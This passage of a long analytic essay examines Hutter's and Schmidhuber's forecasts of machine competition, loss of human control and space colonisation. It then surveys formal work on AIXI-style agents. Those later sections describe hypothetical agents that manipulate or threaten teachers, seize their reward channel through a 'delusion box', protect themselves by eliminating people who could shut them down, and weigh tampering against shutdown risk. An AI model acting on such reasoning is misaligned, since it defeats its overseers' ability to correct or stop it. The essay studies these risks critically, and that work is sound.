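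Selection works only if agents differ and pass their differences on. A company that runs a million copies of one model has a million agents with much the same goals, so selection has little to act on. For now, people also decide which models to copy, as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and they usually choose models they find useful. Hutter's argument applies once machines make these decisions, and he simply asserted that they eventually will.

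Another weakness is that an agent can compete for resources without wanting them for their own sake. One that wanted to protect humans could gather resources as eagerly as its rivals because they would help it do so, and use them on people later. Selection would not remove its goal while it kept saving, but once it started spending, it would grow more slowly than a rival that spent nothing on people. Benevolent agents could therefore last longer than Hutter suggested, especially with a large initial lead, but they would eventually need some way to end the competition.

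Hutter thought constructive global collaboration could replace the competition if somebody could stop violators quickly and effectively. This might require a single world government, the loss of privacy and severe limits on freedom, as in an ant hill. A society could also produce only individuals who conform, though this might make them less creative. Or a single mind might inhabit the virtual world from the beginning. He thought such worlds could be more peaceful than those created by evolution. He gave no reason to consider them unlikely, but left them out of the rest of the paper. That is a large omission, because whether humans keep any control could depend on which kind of world comes about.

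Human history also suggests that selection can take effect slowly. Hutter noted that more intelligent people now tend to have more power or money but fewer children. In a 2020 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said that the core human goal is to survive and spread, but that the world is so nice that people have time to develop arbitrary other interests. Machines might have a similar period of leisure, but by his 2012 argument it would last only until resources became scarce.

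### Cheap copies and the value of a life

Hutter expected individual lives to lose much of their value well before any singularity. Once someone has developed a software mind, another copy needs only the memory and computing power to run it. Hutter argued that societies value life because it is expensive to produce and replace, and that people value their own lives because evolution selects organisms that do. He thought moral codes mainly reflect these facts, so people would have less motive to value life if it became cheap.

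As precedents, he noted that machines reduced the value of physical labour and that expert knowledge became less valuable as it moved from manuscripts to printed books to electronic files. He expected governments to stop paying his own salary when a digital version of him could produce the same research essentially for free. Backups would also change behaviour, because a mind with a copy of itself from yesterday could try something dangerous and fun, knowing that it would lose at most a day.

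Hutter concluded that it might be ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, slow down, experiment on or even kill AIs, as people already do with software, and that laws against this might never emerge. This is plausible as a prediction, because people are often careless with things they can easily replace, but it is weak as ethics, because how easily a mind can be replaced has no bearing on whether it can suffer. Hutter believes that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, so by his own account these AIs would have experiences.

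The argument also matters for biological humans, who have no backups. Hutter thought that much of society depends on a high regard for human life, and that other goals would eventually replace this regard if virtual life became easy to create. People would then live alongside minds that had much less reason to care about rules against killing.

By 2024 Hutter was more concerned about the machines themselves. In a keynote that November, he said that an AI might at some point become conscious and that people might then want to keep it safe for its own sake, according to the forum transcript *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. He added that an AI that blew up could be dangerous for others too.

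### What he declined to judge

Near the end of the 2012 paper, Hutter wrote that he had considered only which futures were plausible, not whether they were desirable. One reason was that he did not know how much influence people have over the future. He asked, "Can evolutionary forces be beaten?" The other was that he thought desirability was subjective, and that it was unclear whose wishes should count: those of all humans, the dominant species, or the government in power at the time. He wondered whether any value could be universal, but considered the question beyond the scope of the article.

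His first reason doesn't really justify withholding judgment. People can judge an outcome to be terrible even if they can't prevent it, and the judgment is more useful if they might be able to. Hutter thought that resisting technology and market forces was politically very difficult but not impossible. He suggested that a singularity might already be unavoidable, comparing society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but whose engines are too weak. He thought the most likely thing to stop a singularity was people deciding against it, but he didn't consider that very likely.

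Hutter seems agnostic about whether these futures are good. He was also agnostic about whether intelligence would explode. He was sure that a society of software minds with rapidly growing computing power would speed up, but thought intelligence might have an upper limit. Hanson read him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human. That slightly overstates Hutter's doubt, because he wrote that he doubted humans were near the limit but could not rule it out.

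Hutter was much less agnostic about control. He wrote that this century "may" witness a singularity, but that people "will" lose control of the machines' goals. These statements are consistent, because humans could lose control gradually, without any explosion, or to machines that were simply faster and more numerous. The second statement is conditional, however, because he had already assumed that nothing would interrupt the development of ever more capable machines.

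Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived as helpless spectators, though Hutter never called it one. He explicitly mentioned human extinction only as something that might prevent a singularity. His outward explosion could also leave no biological humans, but he described it in terms of outsiders, matter and rates of expansion. Someone who shares his view of uploads might say that humanity's potential survives in the insiders. But the selection argument would then apply to the uploads too, and any who cared about something other than resources would tend to disappear.

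### From raising a child to designing an agent

On 26 August 2015, Hutter appeared on the radio programme of the American host Art Bell. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a summary in the Bell broadcast archive From the High Desert, he expected human-level AGI between 2035 and 2045. That was later than 2028, the year by which Legg gave it an even chance. Hutter rated AI ten out of ten for chess, about seven for recognising speech, three for driving and one for cooking.

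He described several possible futures. Machines might see humans as threats, people's brains might atrophy as implants took over their functions, or people might upload themselves into a simulation. The last two were already in the 2012 paper. The first was new, because the danger in that paper came from machines wanting the resources people used, and did not depend on machines fearing people.

Hutter also suggested making AI safer by raising it like a child. It would start as a blank slate in a human environment, and people would reward and punish it. He hoped it would learn to value human life and would not kill people once it surpassed them.

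Five years later, he used the same comparison to explain why this might fail. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a household robot could learn from its owner's rewards and punishments, and that this should work reasonably well as long as the robot stayed below human level. At human level, he said, the situation becomes "critical". He said parents can control small children reasonably well, but rewards don't work so well on older ones.

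He also pointed out that choosing the right reward is difficult even for simple machines. An elevator rewarded for keeping waiting times short will pick people up and never let them out. If time spent inside counts too, it may leave the people on the top floor waiting forever, because collecting them isn't worth the trip.

Hutter then described an agent that needs no reward from people. His colleague Laurent Orseau had modified AIXI so that its reward was the amount it learned about the world. An early version would get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, because the noise always contains something new, but a later version could cope with randomness. Hutter called this agent, in a sense, the optimal scientist. It would have to survive to keep learning, and it might build helpers or explore space. He presented it as a beautiful model and did not go on to discuss what such an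 agent might do to people in its way. When Fridman asked Hutter about his own reward function, he said it was to build an AGI.

Hutter began to write more directly about safety before he joined DeepMind. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote that AGI has many potential benefits but also raises serious safety concerns. They surveyed the known problems and devoted the longest part of the review to ideas for designing safe AGI. Hutter's publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes an April 2024 technical report he wrote with Michael Cohen, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Imitation learning means training a machine to copy what people do.

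A month later, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) ended their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by asking whether people will inevitably build superintelligent agents and what the consequences might be. In November, Hutter gave a keynote on artificial superintelligence (ASI), "ASI Safety via AIXI", at the Australian AI Safety Forum. He wrote in the abstract that very intelligent agents would be expected to act to further their goals, which could be hazardous unless those goals were aligned with human ones.

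This is a clear change of emphasis from 2012, when he expected the designers' choice of goals to matter little in the long run because selection would override it. In 2024 he was looking for designs that would keep an agent safe. The transcript *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* mentions agents that leave risky decisions to a human mentor, agents too short-sighted to gain much from seeking power, and agents that prefer to shut down once they become superhuman. Part of the difference is due to the audience, since he was replying to a philosopher in 2012 and speaking at a safety forum in 2024. He was also already interested in such questions in 2012, when he asked, for example, whether AIXI would threaten its teachers to get more reward.

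But Hutter's newer safety designs do not resolve the older selection argument, because they concern what a single agent will do, whereas the argument concerns which agents will survive in a population. An agent that seeks no power and shuts itself down when it becomes too capable would lose to its rivals. Such designs could still work if everybody used them, or if somebody stopped people from building anything more ambitious. Making one agent safe does not bring about either condition, and an unambitious agent is unlikely to enforce them.

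### *Job-Less Utopia*

Hutter's 2026 book, *Job-Less Utopia: Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI*, is about what happens when machines take almost all the jobs. According to its Amazon description, reproduced in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, he defends 13 theses on economics, employment, welfare design, democracy, meaning and geopolitics. He argues that new jobs will stop replacing lost ones, and that forcing everyone to work would produce socially wasteful "bullshit jobs". He proposes to tax these jobs and to use several other taxes to pay everyone a guaranteed income. He expects the "crisis of meaning" in a world without work to be temporary, because he thinks it comes from culture, not human nature.

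Those six subjects don't include extinction or alignment. This is weak evidence that Hutter has stopped worrying about them, because a book on macroeconomics can reasonably omit them and his 2024 textbook has a chapter on safety. But the plan does depend on control, because people can tax the output of machines and share it out only if somebody who answers to them still controls the machines or their owners.

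In a hostile review of *Job-Less Utopia*, the blogger Fernando Borretti complained that AI had written nearly every sentence. He quotes a passage in which Hutter thanks Anthropic's model Claude as a diligent editor and says that he reviewed, revised and approved all the text. The arguments can therefore count as Hutter's, but it would be risky to read much into a particular word.

Hutter accepts in the book that automation would weaken ordinary people. Workers have had political power partly because they could strike, and a strike has no force when nobody needs the strikers' work. A guaranteed income would restore their livelihood but not their influence over production. His main answer is that functioning democracies will correct themselves, because the people who lose their jobs will be a majority and will vote for redistribution. He also suggests that rulers would fear a revolt, but concedes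 that this deterrent would weaken quickly once rulers had autonomous weapons.

Borretti objected that people who are economically useless, disarmed and under constant surveillance would have no way to keep their political power, even if their constitution guaranteed it. Hutter does discuss the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil or other resources does not need its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. One of his counterexamples is the United States, which funded itself mainly through tariffs for its first 150 years and remained a democracy. Borretti replied that tariffs are a poor comparison, because the trade they taxed still depended on human labour. That objection is strong, because an American government that lost its workers would have lost its tariffs too, whereas a government with fully automated factories would not need workers at all.

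The weakness is much the same as the one outsiders faced in the 2012 paper. People whom nobody needs, and who cannot fight back, depend on the goodwill of the powerful. In the book, Hutter hopes that voters can restrain the powerful, who are governments and the owners of machines. The powerful in the 2012 paper were the machines themselves, and he did not expect anyone to restrain them for long. Both accounts could be right if a period of prosperity under human government comes first, but his selection argument would then limit how long the utopia could last.

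## Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that machines will succeed humans

Hutter withheld judgment on the futures he described, whereas Schmidhuber has told audiences for years that machines will surpass humans and that this is nothing to fear. His answers to Kruel in June 2011 were less reassuring. When Kruel asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe humans out, he replied, "Low for the next few months." Almost anyone would have agreed, including Legg, who thought human-level AI was probably years away. Schmidhuber gave no estimate for the century, so his answer is not comparable with Legg's 5 to 50 per cent.

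In the same interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber thought it highly probable "for the next few decades" that an AI at or below the human level could make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, mainly because some of his own group's work seemed close to achieving this. When Kruel asked how AI compared with other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed that AI risks were "less predictable". If he found them hard to predict, he had little basis for calling them small, though his answer doesn't rank them above or below the others.

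### The argument against provably friendly AI

Kruel also asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build AGI. Schmidhuber replied with an extract from his paper *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), a response to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The extract begins, "All attempts at making sure there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed." In the paper's abstract, he complained that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists knew.

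Schmidhuber's argument starts from the Gödel machine, his self-rewriting program, whose owner can give it any utility function without changing the rest of the design. He supposed that somebody would eventually post the code for a practical version. Many users would then run it with different goals, which would often conflict at least partly with those of humans. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals helped their machines multiply and dominate, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

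This argument is strong because it holds even if every machine does exactly what its owner asked. A perfect method for making AI friendly would not help, because people could choose not to use it. Hutter's selection argument reaches a similar conclusion, but it depends on machines building other machines with goals of their own. Schmidhuber's argument requires only a large number of human users, so the competition he describes could begin as soon as the code was public.

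He also had a reason to think that nobody could contain such code. Asked in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* what he believed that 95 per cent of humanity would reject, Schmidhuber said that intelligence is simple, and that about ten lines of pseudocode could hold everything needed for a continually self-improving system. Anyone could memorise ten lines of code, whereas governments can guard uranium because it is scarce and hard to enrich.

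The word "only" limits the argument to ruling out a world in which every AI is provably friendly. People could still try to make the first powerful AI friendly, as Legg wanted to do, or the strongest one. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the contributors, Chalmers accepted something close to Schmidhuber's premise. He thought it was probably inevitable that somebody would produce an AI above the human level and leave it unconfined, but he concluded that it would presumably be better if the first one were benign.

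A reader of Schmidhuber's interview with Kruel noticed that he seemed to believe in a very fast rise to superintelligence but not in a single dominant AI, and suspected a contradiction. If one machine could become massively superhuman in a few days, it might shut out its rivals before most users had theirs running. Its owner's values would then determine the outcome, without a long competition. Another reader replied that the world is a big place, and that an AGI without physical means could run into many practical obstacles.

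Schmidhuber's two answers are compatible if machines become intelligent much faster than they gain control of factories and armies, or if many users start at about the same time, as one would expect after somebody posts the code publicly. But if one developer built an intelligent machine well before the others and kept the code private, that machine, if friendly, might be able to protect people from unfriendly later ones. The argument is therefore strong against relying on everyone to behave well voluntarily, but weaker against a plan for one developer to gain and keep a lead.

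Chalmers did not discuss this argument in his response to Schmidhuber. He was more interested in the claim that AI research was nearly there, and he advised some caution about bold claims from AI researchers advocating their own frameworks. He was wary because implementations of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory, and he wanted evidence that a Gödel machine capable of starting an intelligence explosion was practically possible within the next century.

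His doubts were reasonable, but the argument about friendliness applies to any capable system that people can copy and redirect, not just a Gödel machine. Companies now publish the trained weights of capable language models, and users retrain them for purposes the developers did not choose, including some they tried to prevent. This is a mild form of what Schmidhuber predicted. The main difference is that people still decide which versions spread.

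### Whether to publish the recipe

One reader agreed with the argument but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't taken it further. The reader wrote that if such a recipe would make unfriendly AI unavoidable, whoever discovered it shouldn't publish it. The reader had the impression that refusing to publish was literally unthinkable in academia, and that this could be very dangerous. Kruel offered to email Schmidhuber again if the reader would write the question. Another commenter advised him to consider the downsides first, since criticism from laymen might put a prominent researcher off the whole subject.

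The case for secrecy is weaker if several groups are close to the same discovery. Suppose ten groups each make it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Schmidhuber could fairly say that secrecy is therefore unlikely to work permanently. But it could still delay the discovery's spread, and he never explained why a delay would be worthless. A few extra years might be enough to find a safer design, or to agree on rules for who may run a dangerous one.

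He has since described the wide distribution of AI as a benefit. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an undated piece reposted by a user on the forum of the search engine Mojeek, he predicts that an AI data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. He expects smaller, cheaper computers running open-source software to soon do what large data centres do now. He concludes that AI will not be controlled by a few big companies, and that everyone will own cheap, powerful and transparent AI that improves their lives.

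This is a good answer to people who fear that a handful of companies will end up with all the power, which is the main weakness of Hutter's plan for a jobless society. However, Schmidhuber's 2011 argument began from this same situation, in which everyone owns powerful AI, including users whose goals conflict with other people's. His figures also suggest that the cost of computing could slow the spread of dangerous systems for quite a while. At his rate, the price of that data centre would take 25 years to fall to $5 million, which many thousands of organisations could afford.

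### The convergence of history

Schmidhuber's best-known date for a turning point, about 2040, comes from a pattern he saw in the history of computing. He presented it in 2003 in *The New AI* as "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage conceived the programmable computer about two centuries later, and about a century after that Kurt Gödel laid the foundations of computer science and Konrad Zuse built a working machine. The World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. Each gap is roughly half as long as the one before it. If this continues, the next gaps will be 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, and infinitely many revolutions will fit into 50 years:

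$$1990+25+12.5+6.25+\cdots=1990+50=2040$$

He called the end point Omega, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber extended the pattern to more than 40,000 years of human history. He measured time in lifetimes of 80 years, counted back from 2040, and allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. His 2007 companion paper on the past and future of AI, *2006*, continued the list to about 2030.

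| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate year | What he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
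| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, universal AI |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a human brain |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Possibly, runaway self-improvement by practical Gödel machines |

Schmidhuber phrased the last entry as a question and told readers to take the whole list with a grain of salt. He wrote that he was born in 1963, was very interested in witnessing Omega, and perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040, so he might be picking out the patterns that fitted his wishes.

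He also showed how a historian in 1525 could have made the same mistake. Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation started about 24 years after that. Continuing this series of halving intervals would have put the end of history at about 1540. Schmidhuber suspected that people, and the societies that write history books, give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. They might remember as much about the period from two to four lifetimes ago as about the period from four to eight lifetimes ago. Important events would then always seem to be speeding up, whatever had actually happened, which might explain why there have always been many prophets announcing that the end is near.

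This explanation is more convincing than the pattern. The entries are loose enough to fit many dates. He listed both the Mongol Empire's greatest extent and the Reformation under 1400, although the empire reached that extent in the late 1200s and the Reformation began in 1517. Both are nearly twice as far from 1400 as his margin of error allows. The seven oldest entries would also fit 2006, the year in which he was writing, as well as 2040, because a shift of 34 years is only about 5 per cent of eight lifetimes and even less of the longer periods. The claim that history converges in 2040 rather than in his own present therefore depends on the few most recent entries, where a contemporary's judgment of what matters is least reliable.

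His forecasts from the pattern had mixed results. In 2003 he expected an upheaval in about 2015, "if any", and was confident that it would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. Deep learning transformed the field around that time, but through neural networks that learn by making many small adjustments, the other strand of his research. In the companion paper he also predicted that by 2031 there would be fairly general problem-solvers that outdid most if not all humans in many areas of commercial interest. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it. It now looks like a good forecast, especially for programming, and it doesn't depend on history converging.

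In 2006 Schmidhuber assumed that computers became about 1,000 times faster per decade. By the time of the BCG interview, he was saying instead that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, or 100 times per decade. He estimated that the human cortex had 100,000 times more connections than the LSTM networks of the day. Five tenfold improvements would close that gap in 25 years, so by 2041 people could buy a network with as many connections as a cortex for the same price. This is almost the same date as Omega, but the argument is much better because he could check the price trend against decades of records. However, it doesn't show whether a network of that size would think as well as a person.

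In December 2017, according to The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber expected machines smarter than humans within two decades. Earlier that year he had told a United Nations summit that human-level AI would come within the next few decades and superhuman AI very soon afterwards, but that no one could say exactly when. He has therefore kept to roughly the same period since 2003, though for different reasons.

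### Factories in the asteroid belt

Schmidhuber expects machines to spend most of their future away from Earth. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he recalled that the AIs he hoped to leave in charge when he retired would also colonise the universe in a way not feasible for humans. This part of his view began as an ambition, so his own warning about patterns that fit one's desires applies to it too.

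At the WIRED2016 conference, Schmidhuber said that by 2050 there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, and that AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. The headline of Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* combines the two forecasts, which makes him sound much rasher than he was. He said the AIs would be scientists that set their own goals and explored out of curiosity. "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok," he said.

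According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told the United Nations summit in June 2017 that AIs would move into space because they would realise, as people did long ago, that most resources lie outside the thin film of the biosphere. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This argument is the most persuasive part of the forecast, because machines would find far more energy and materials in space and would not need air, food or protection from years of weightlessness. A robot could spend centuries on a journey if it can be switched off, whereas a human crew would have to raise several generations on board.

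The dates are less persuasive. A trillion is about 2 to the power of 40, so a population starting from one factory would have to double about 40 times to reach a trillion. If the first factory had started work in the asteroid belt at the end of 2026, the population would need to double about every seven months to get there by mid-2050. Nobody has built a self-replicating factory on Earth yet. If the first one starts in 2040, the population will have to double about every three months. A superintelligence might manage this, but the forecast leaves very little time between inventing the machines and filling the asteroid belt with them.

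By the time of the summit, Schmidhuber had also shortened his estimate of how long AIs would take to cross the galaxy, from a few million years to a few hundred thousand. He said they would travel by radio at the speed of light and that the expansion would start this century. The shorter period is physically possible, since the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across. But AIs can travel by radio only to places that already have a receiver and a computer to run them, and something slower than light has to carry the first receivers and computers there. Crossing the galaxy in 300,000 years would require an average speed of a third of the speed of light, compared with about 3 per cent for a crossing in three million years.

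Neither correction affects his main claim that humans "are not going to stay the crown of creation". He compared the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and said that people could still feel beauty in being part of it. In remarks on organism.earth, he points out that civilisation has lasted about 13,000 years, roughly a millionth of the age of the universe, and that from far enough away the first farmer and the first person to have AI are almost the same person. Schmidhuber (2022) placed his 97-page history of AI on a similar timeline, from the Big Bang to a time when the universe will be many times older than it is now, and he kept that timeline when he revised the work in December 2025.

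Schmidhuber's forecast for the galaxy leaves out the next few decades, the period that matters most for existential risk. The forecast would come true if machines killed everyone in 2045 and then left for the asteroid belt, but also if they left peacefully and people lived on Earth for another million years, so it doesn't indicate how dangerous those decades will be.

### Hydrogen bombs and longer lives

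Schmidhuber is quite optimistic about the nearer future, which the remarks on organism.earth describe as centred on humans. In interviews in 2023, when public warnings about AI were in the news, he said that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. He also thought people should be more afraid of hydrogen bombs, a decades-old technology that could destroy civilisation without AI.

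This is a reasonable comparison of present dangers. Nuclear-armed states could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, and the AI systems of 2023 could do nothing of the kind by themselves. But the comparison has the same limit as his "next few months" in 2011. He expects machines to become far more capable than people within decades, and the danger from hydrogen bombs today is very little evidence about the danger from those machines. In the 2012 symposium, Chalmers had already answered a similar argument from another contributor, who thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics than the singularity. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important without making the other unimportant, and that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it.

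The point about longer lives may well be true of most research, but Schmidhuber himself argued in 2011 that the goals that spread need not be the ones most people choose. If nearly all users ask their machines to cure diseases, and a few ask for something that helps a machine multiply, competition favours the few machines given that second goal. He would need some reason to think that the helpful majority could keep the others in check.

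He is similarly relaxed about job losses. He told BCG that countries with many robots per person, such as Japan, Germany, Korea and Switzerland, had low unemployment, and that it is easier to predict which jobs will disappear than which new ones people will create. He also regards almost all present jobs as luxuries, since less than a tenth of the population could grow the food and build and heat the houses. Hutter now argues that new jobs will stop replacing the lost ones. The evidence from factory robots does not settle this, because those robots could do only a few tasks and people could still do the rest. A machine that outperformed people at every cognitive task could take the new jobs as well.

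Schmidhuber said he found the letters about the dangers of AI weird and thought some of the people behind them were just seeking attention, according to VoiceRank, a podcast site. That may be true of some signatories, but it is not a good explanation for why Legg signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, because he had told a little-known blogger much the same thing 12 years earlier.

Schmidhuber's view has changed most since 2011 on what goals the machines will have. He told Kruel that users would choose the goals and competition would select among them, often against human interests. In the later BCG interview, he said that people need not be afraid, because superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) presents a similar view, and its description on VoiceRank adds that AI scientists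 would be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life.

Schmidhuber has been designing curious agents similar to these machines since 1990, which helps explain why he expects them. But in the world he described to Kruel, they would be one kind among many and would have to compete with machines built to make money, win wars or copy themselves. Curiosity might help a machine compete, because a machine that understands the world better can usually do more in it. Protecting people would use up resources without any such advantage, and he did not explain to BCG why machines that protected people would outlast the others.

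## What the theory of AIXI says about dangerous behaviour

Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber started from the same mathematics, so checking whether it implies danger could settle part of their disagreement. Hutter proposed something like this in his 2012 paper on the singularity. He expected competition to make software minds increasingly intelligent, until their society consisted of agents as close to AIXI, the theory's ideal reward-maximiser, as their computers allowed. If so, researchers could learn about that society in advance by studying AIXI.

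Hutter listed questions about AIXI's behaviour and guessed some of the answers. AIXI would probably trust a teacher, but also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. It would probably copy itself if it expected the copies to be useful, and kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect maximum reward after death. It would probably not "take drugs" (hack its own reward system), because it would die and so collect little long-term reward. Hutter didn't guess whether such agents would be killers or friendly, and he wrote that most of the questions were still open.

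Hutter's guess about drugs is hard to reconcile with his guess about teachers. Reward tampering means gaining reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task, which an agent that threatens its teacher is already doing. His reason also covers only tampering that damages the agent. Heroin can ruin a person's health and judgement, but a machine could fix its reward at the maximum and keep all its other abilities. If tampering did endanger the machine, a far-sighted agent could deal with the danger first.

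Other researchers were less confident that machines would not tamper with their rewards. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), surveyed the proposed solutions and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

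### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring of IDSIA and Orseau published one of the first formal treatments, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. The agent can therefore replace whatever it would have observed. The box represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

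An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the highest reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from behaving normally in a world with a box. Trying the box earns more than P on average. Behaving normally earns less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always pays the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

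$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If normal behaviour pays 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83 per cent sure. If it pays 0.5, 67 per cent is enough.

Ring and Orseau found that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. An agent with a fixed goal defined by what it observes can fake the observations, and an agent that gets credit for predicting its inputs can feed itself predictable ones. Both have to block out their real observations to do this, while the reward agent only has to replace its reward and can let everything else through. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from data it made up.

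This matters in the second half of the paper, where the agent's program is part of the world and the world can change it. An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can lose reward only if its program changes. Ring and Orseau worked through a simplified case in which the program either stayed the same or turned into a "simpleton" that always took the same action and saw only zeros. The best reward-seeking agent then behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to survive.

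Hutter was right that death matters to a reward-maximiser, but the risk of death gives the agent a reason to protect itself and need not stop it from tampering. The dangers to the agent would include people who can switch it off. Ring and Orseau thought that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Of these, only eliminating threats is clearly bad for people, and the mathematics doesn't show which the agent would choose. They called their results "statements" and "arguments" because most fell short of theorems and proofs.

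In a footnote, they wrote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. Its proofs show only that a rewrite serves the utility function its owner chose, so if that function counts the reward received, a plan to use the box can pass the proof test.

### Rewards that are wrong

Legg and Hutter worked on the problem with three colleagues in 2017. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the reward an agent observes differs from the true reward its designers have in mind. It treats deliberate tampering as one case of a wider problem that also includes bugs, faulty sensors and badly chosen rewards. In one real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game found it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. In a hypothetical case, a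 household robot finds that water short-circuits its reward sensor, so it stands in the shower all day.

They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. Their first theorem covers the case where the rewards an agent sees can be wrong in any way. Every possible world then has a mirror world, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. As a result, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

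A more surprising theorem assumes that only a limited number of states have wrong rewards, that most of the risky states have fairly high true rewards, and that the agent can move to any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues compared an ordinary reward-maximiser with an agent that tries to maximise only true reward and treats the observed reward as evidence of it. They constructed a set of worlds in which both can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, the regret reaches 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The second agent has no incentive to cheat, but it can't check which rewards are wrong, and the state that looks best may be a corrupt one.

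A machine can therefore fail its designers badly without any wish to deceive them. This worst-case result doesn't show that such failures happen in most worlds. The theorem also covers only missed reward, so a robot that harmlessly wastes its day counts much the same as one that locks its owner out of the house.

The same paper proposes two remedies. One lets the agent learn about a state without being in it. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. If at most q states give false information, and the agent can learn about the shower from more than 2q states, a majority vote must give the right answer. With one unreliable state, three sources are enough. The vote can't correct a mistake that most of the sources share. A single source that the agent knows to be safe also works. Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent designed to maximize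 true reward approaches zero over time. Everitt and colleagues thought that stories about human life and careful evaluations by a supervisor could supply this kind of information.

The other remedy, quantilisation, makes the agent pick at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. The average regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and at most about 0.53 if 10 per cent are. Randomness therefore helps a lot while opportunities for tampering are rare, but a machine able to create new opportunities could make them common.

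### Why long plans favour tampering

Suppose that honest work pays 0.8 per step. To seize the reward channel, an agent must spend 5 steps without pay. If it succeeds, which happens with probability p, it then gets 1 per step. If it fails, its operators shut it down and it gets nothing more. Over T steps, honest work pays 0.8T and seizing the channel pays p(T − 5) on average, so seizing pays more if

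$$p>\frac{0.8\,T}{T-5}$$

The last column of the table assumes that an agent that fails can go back to work. Such an agent needs only p > 20/(T − 5).

| Steps the agent plans for | Chance of success needed if failure means shutdown | Chance needed if it can return to work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

In a plan of fewer than 25 steps, the agent can't earn back the 5 lost steps even if it is certain to succeed. In a long plan, the lost steps hardly matter, which is why many proposed remedies limit how far ahead an agent plans. Without the risk of shutdown, an agent that plans for 1,000 steps would gamble on a 3 per cent chance of success.

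But a short horizon prevents tampering only if tampering takes long enough. If the agent could seize the channel in one step instead of five, doing so would be worthwhile even in a ten-step plan, provided the chance of success exceeded 0.89. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead is also of limited use for long projects.

### An agent with no use for the outside world

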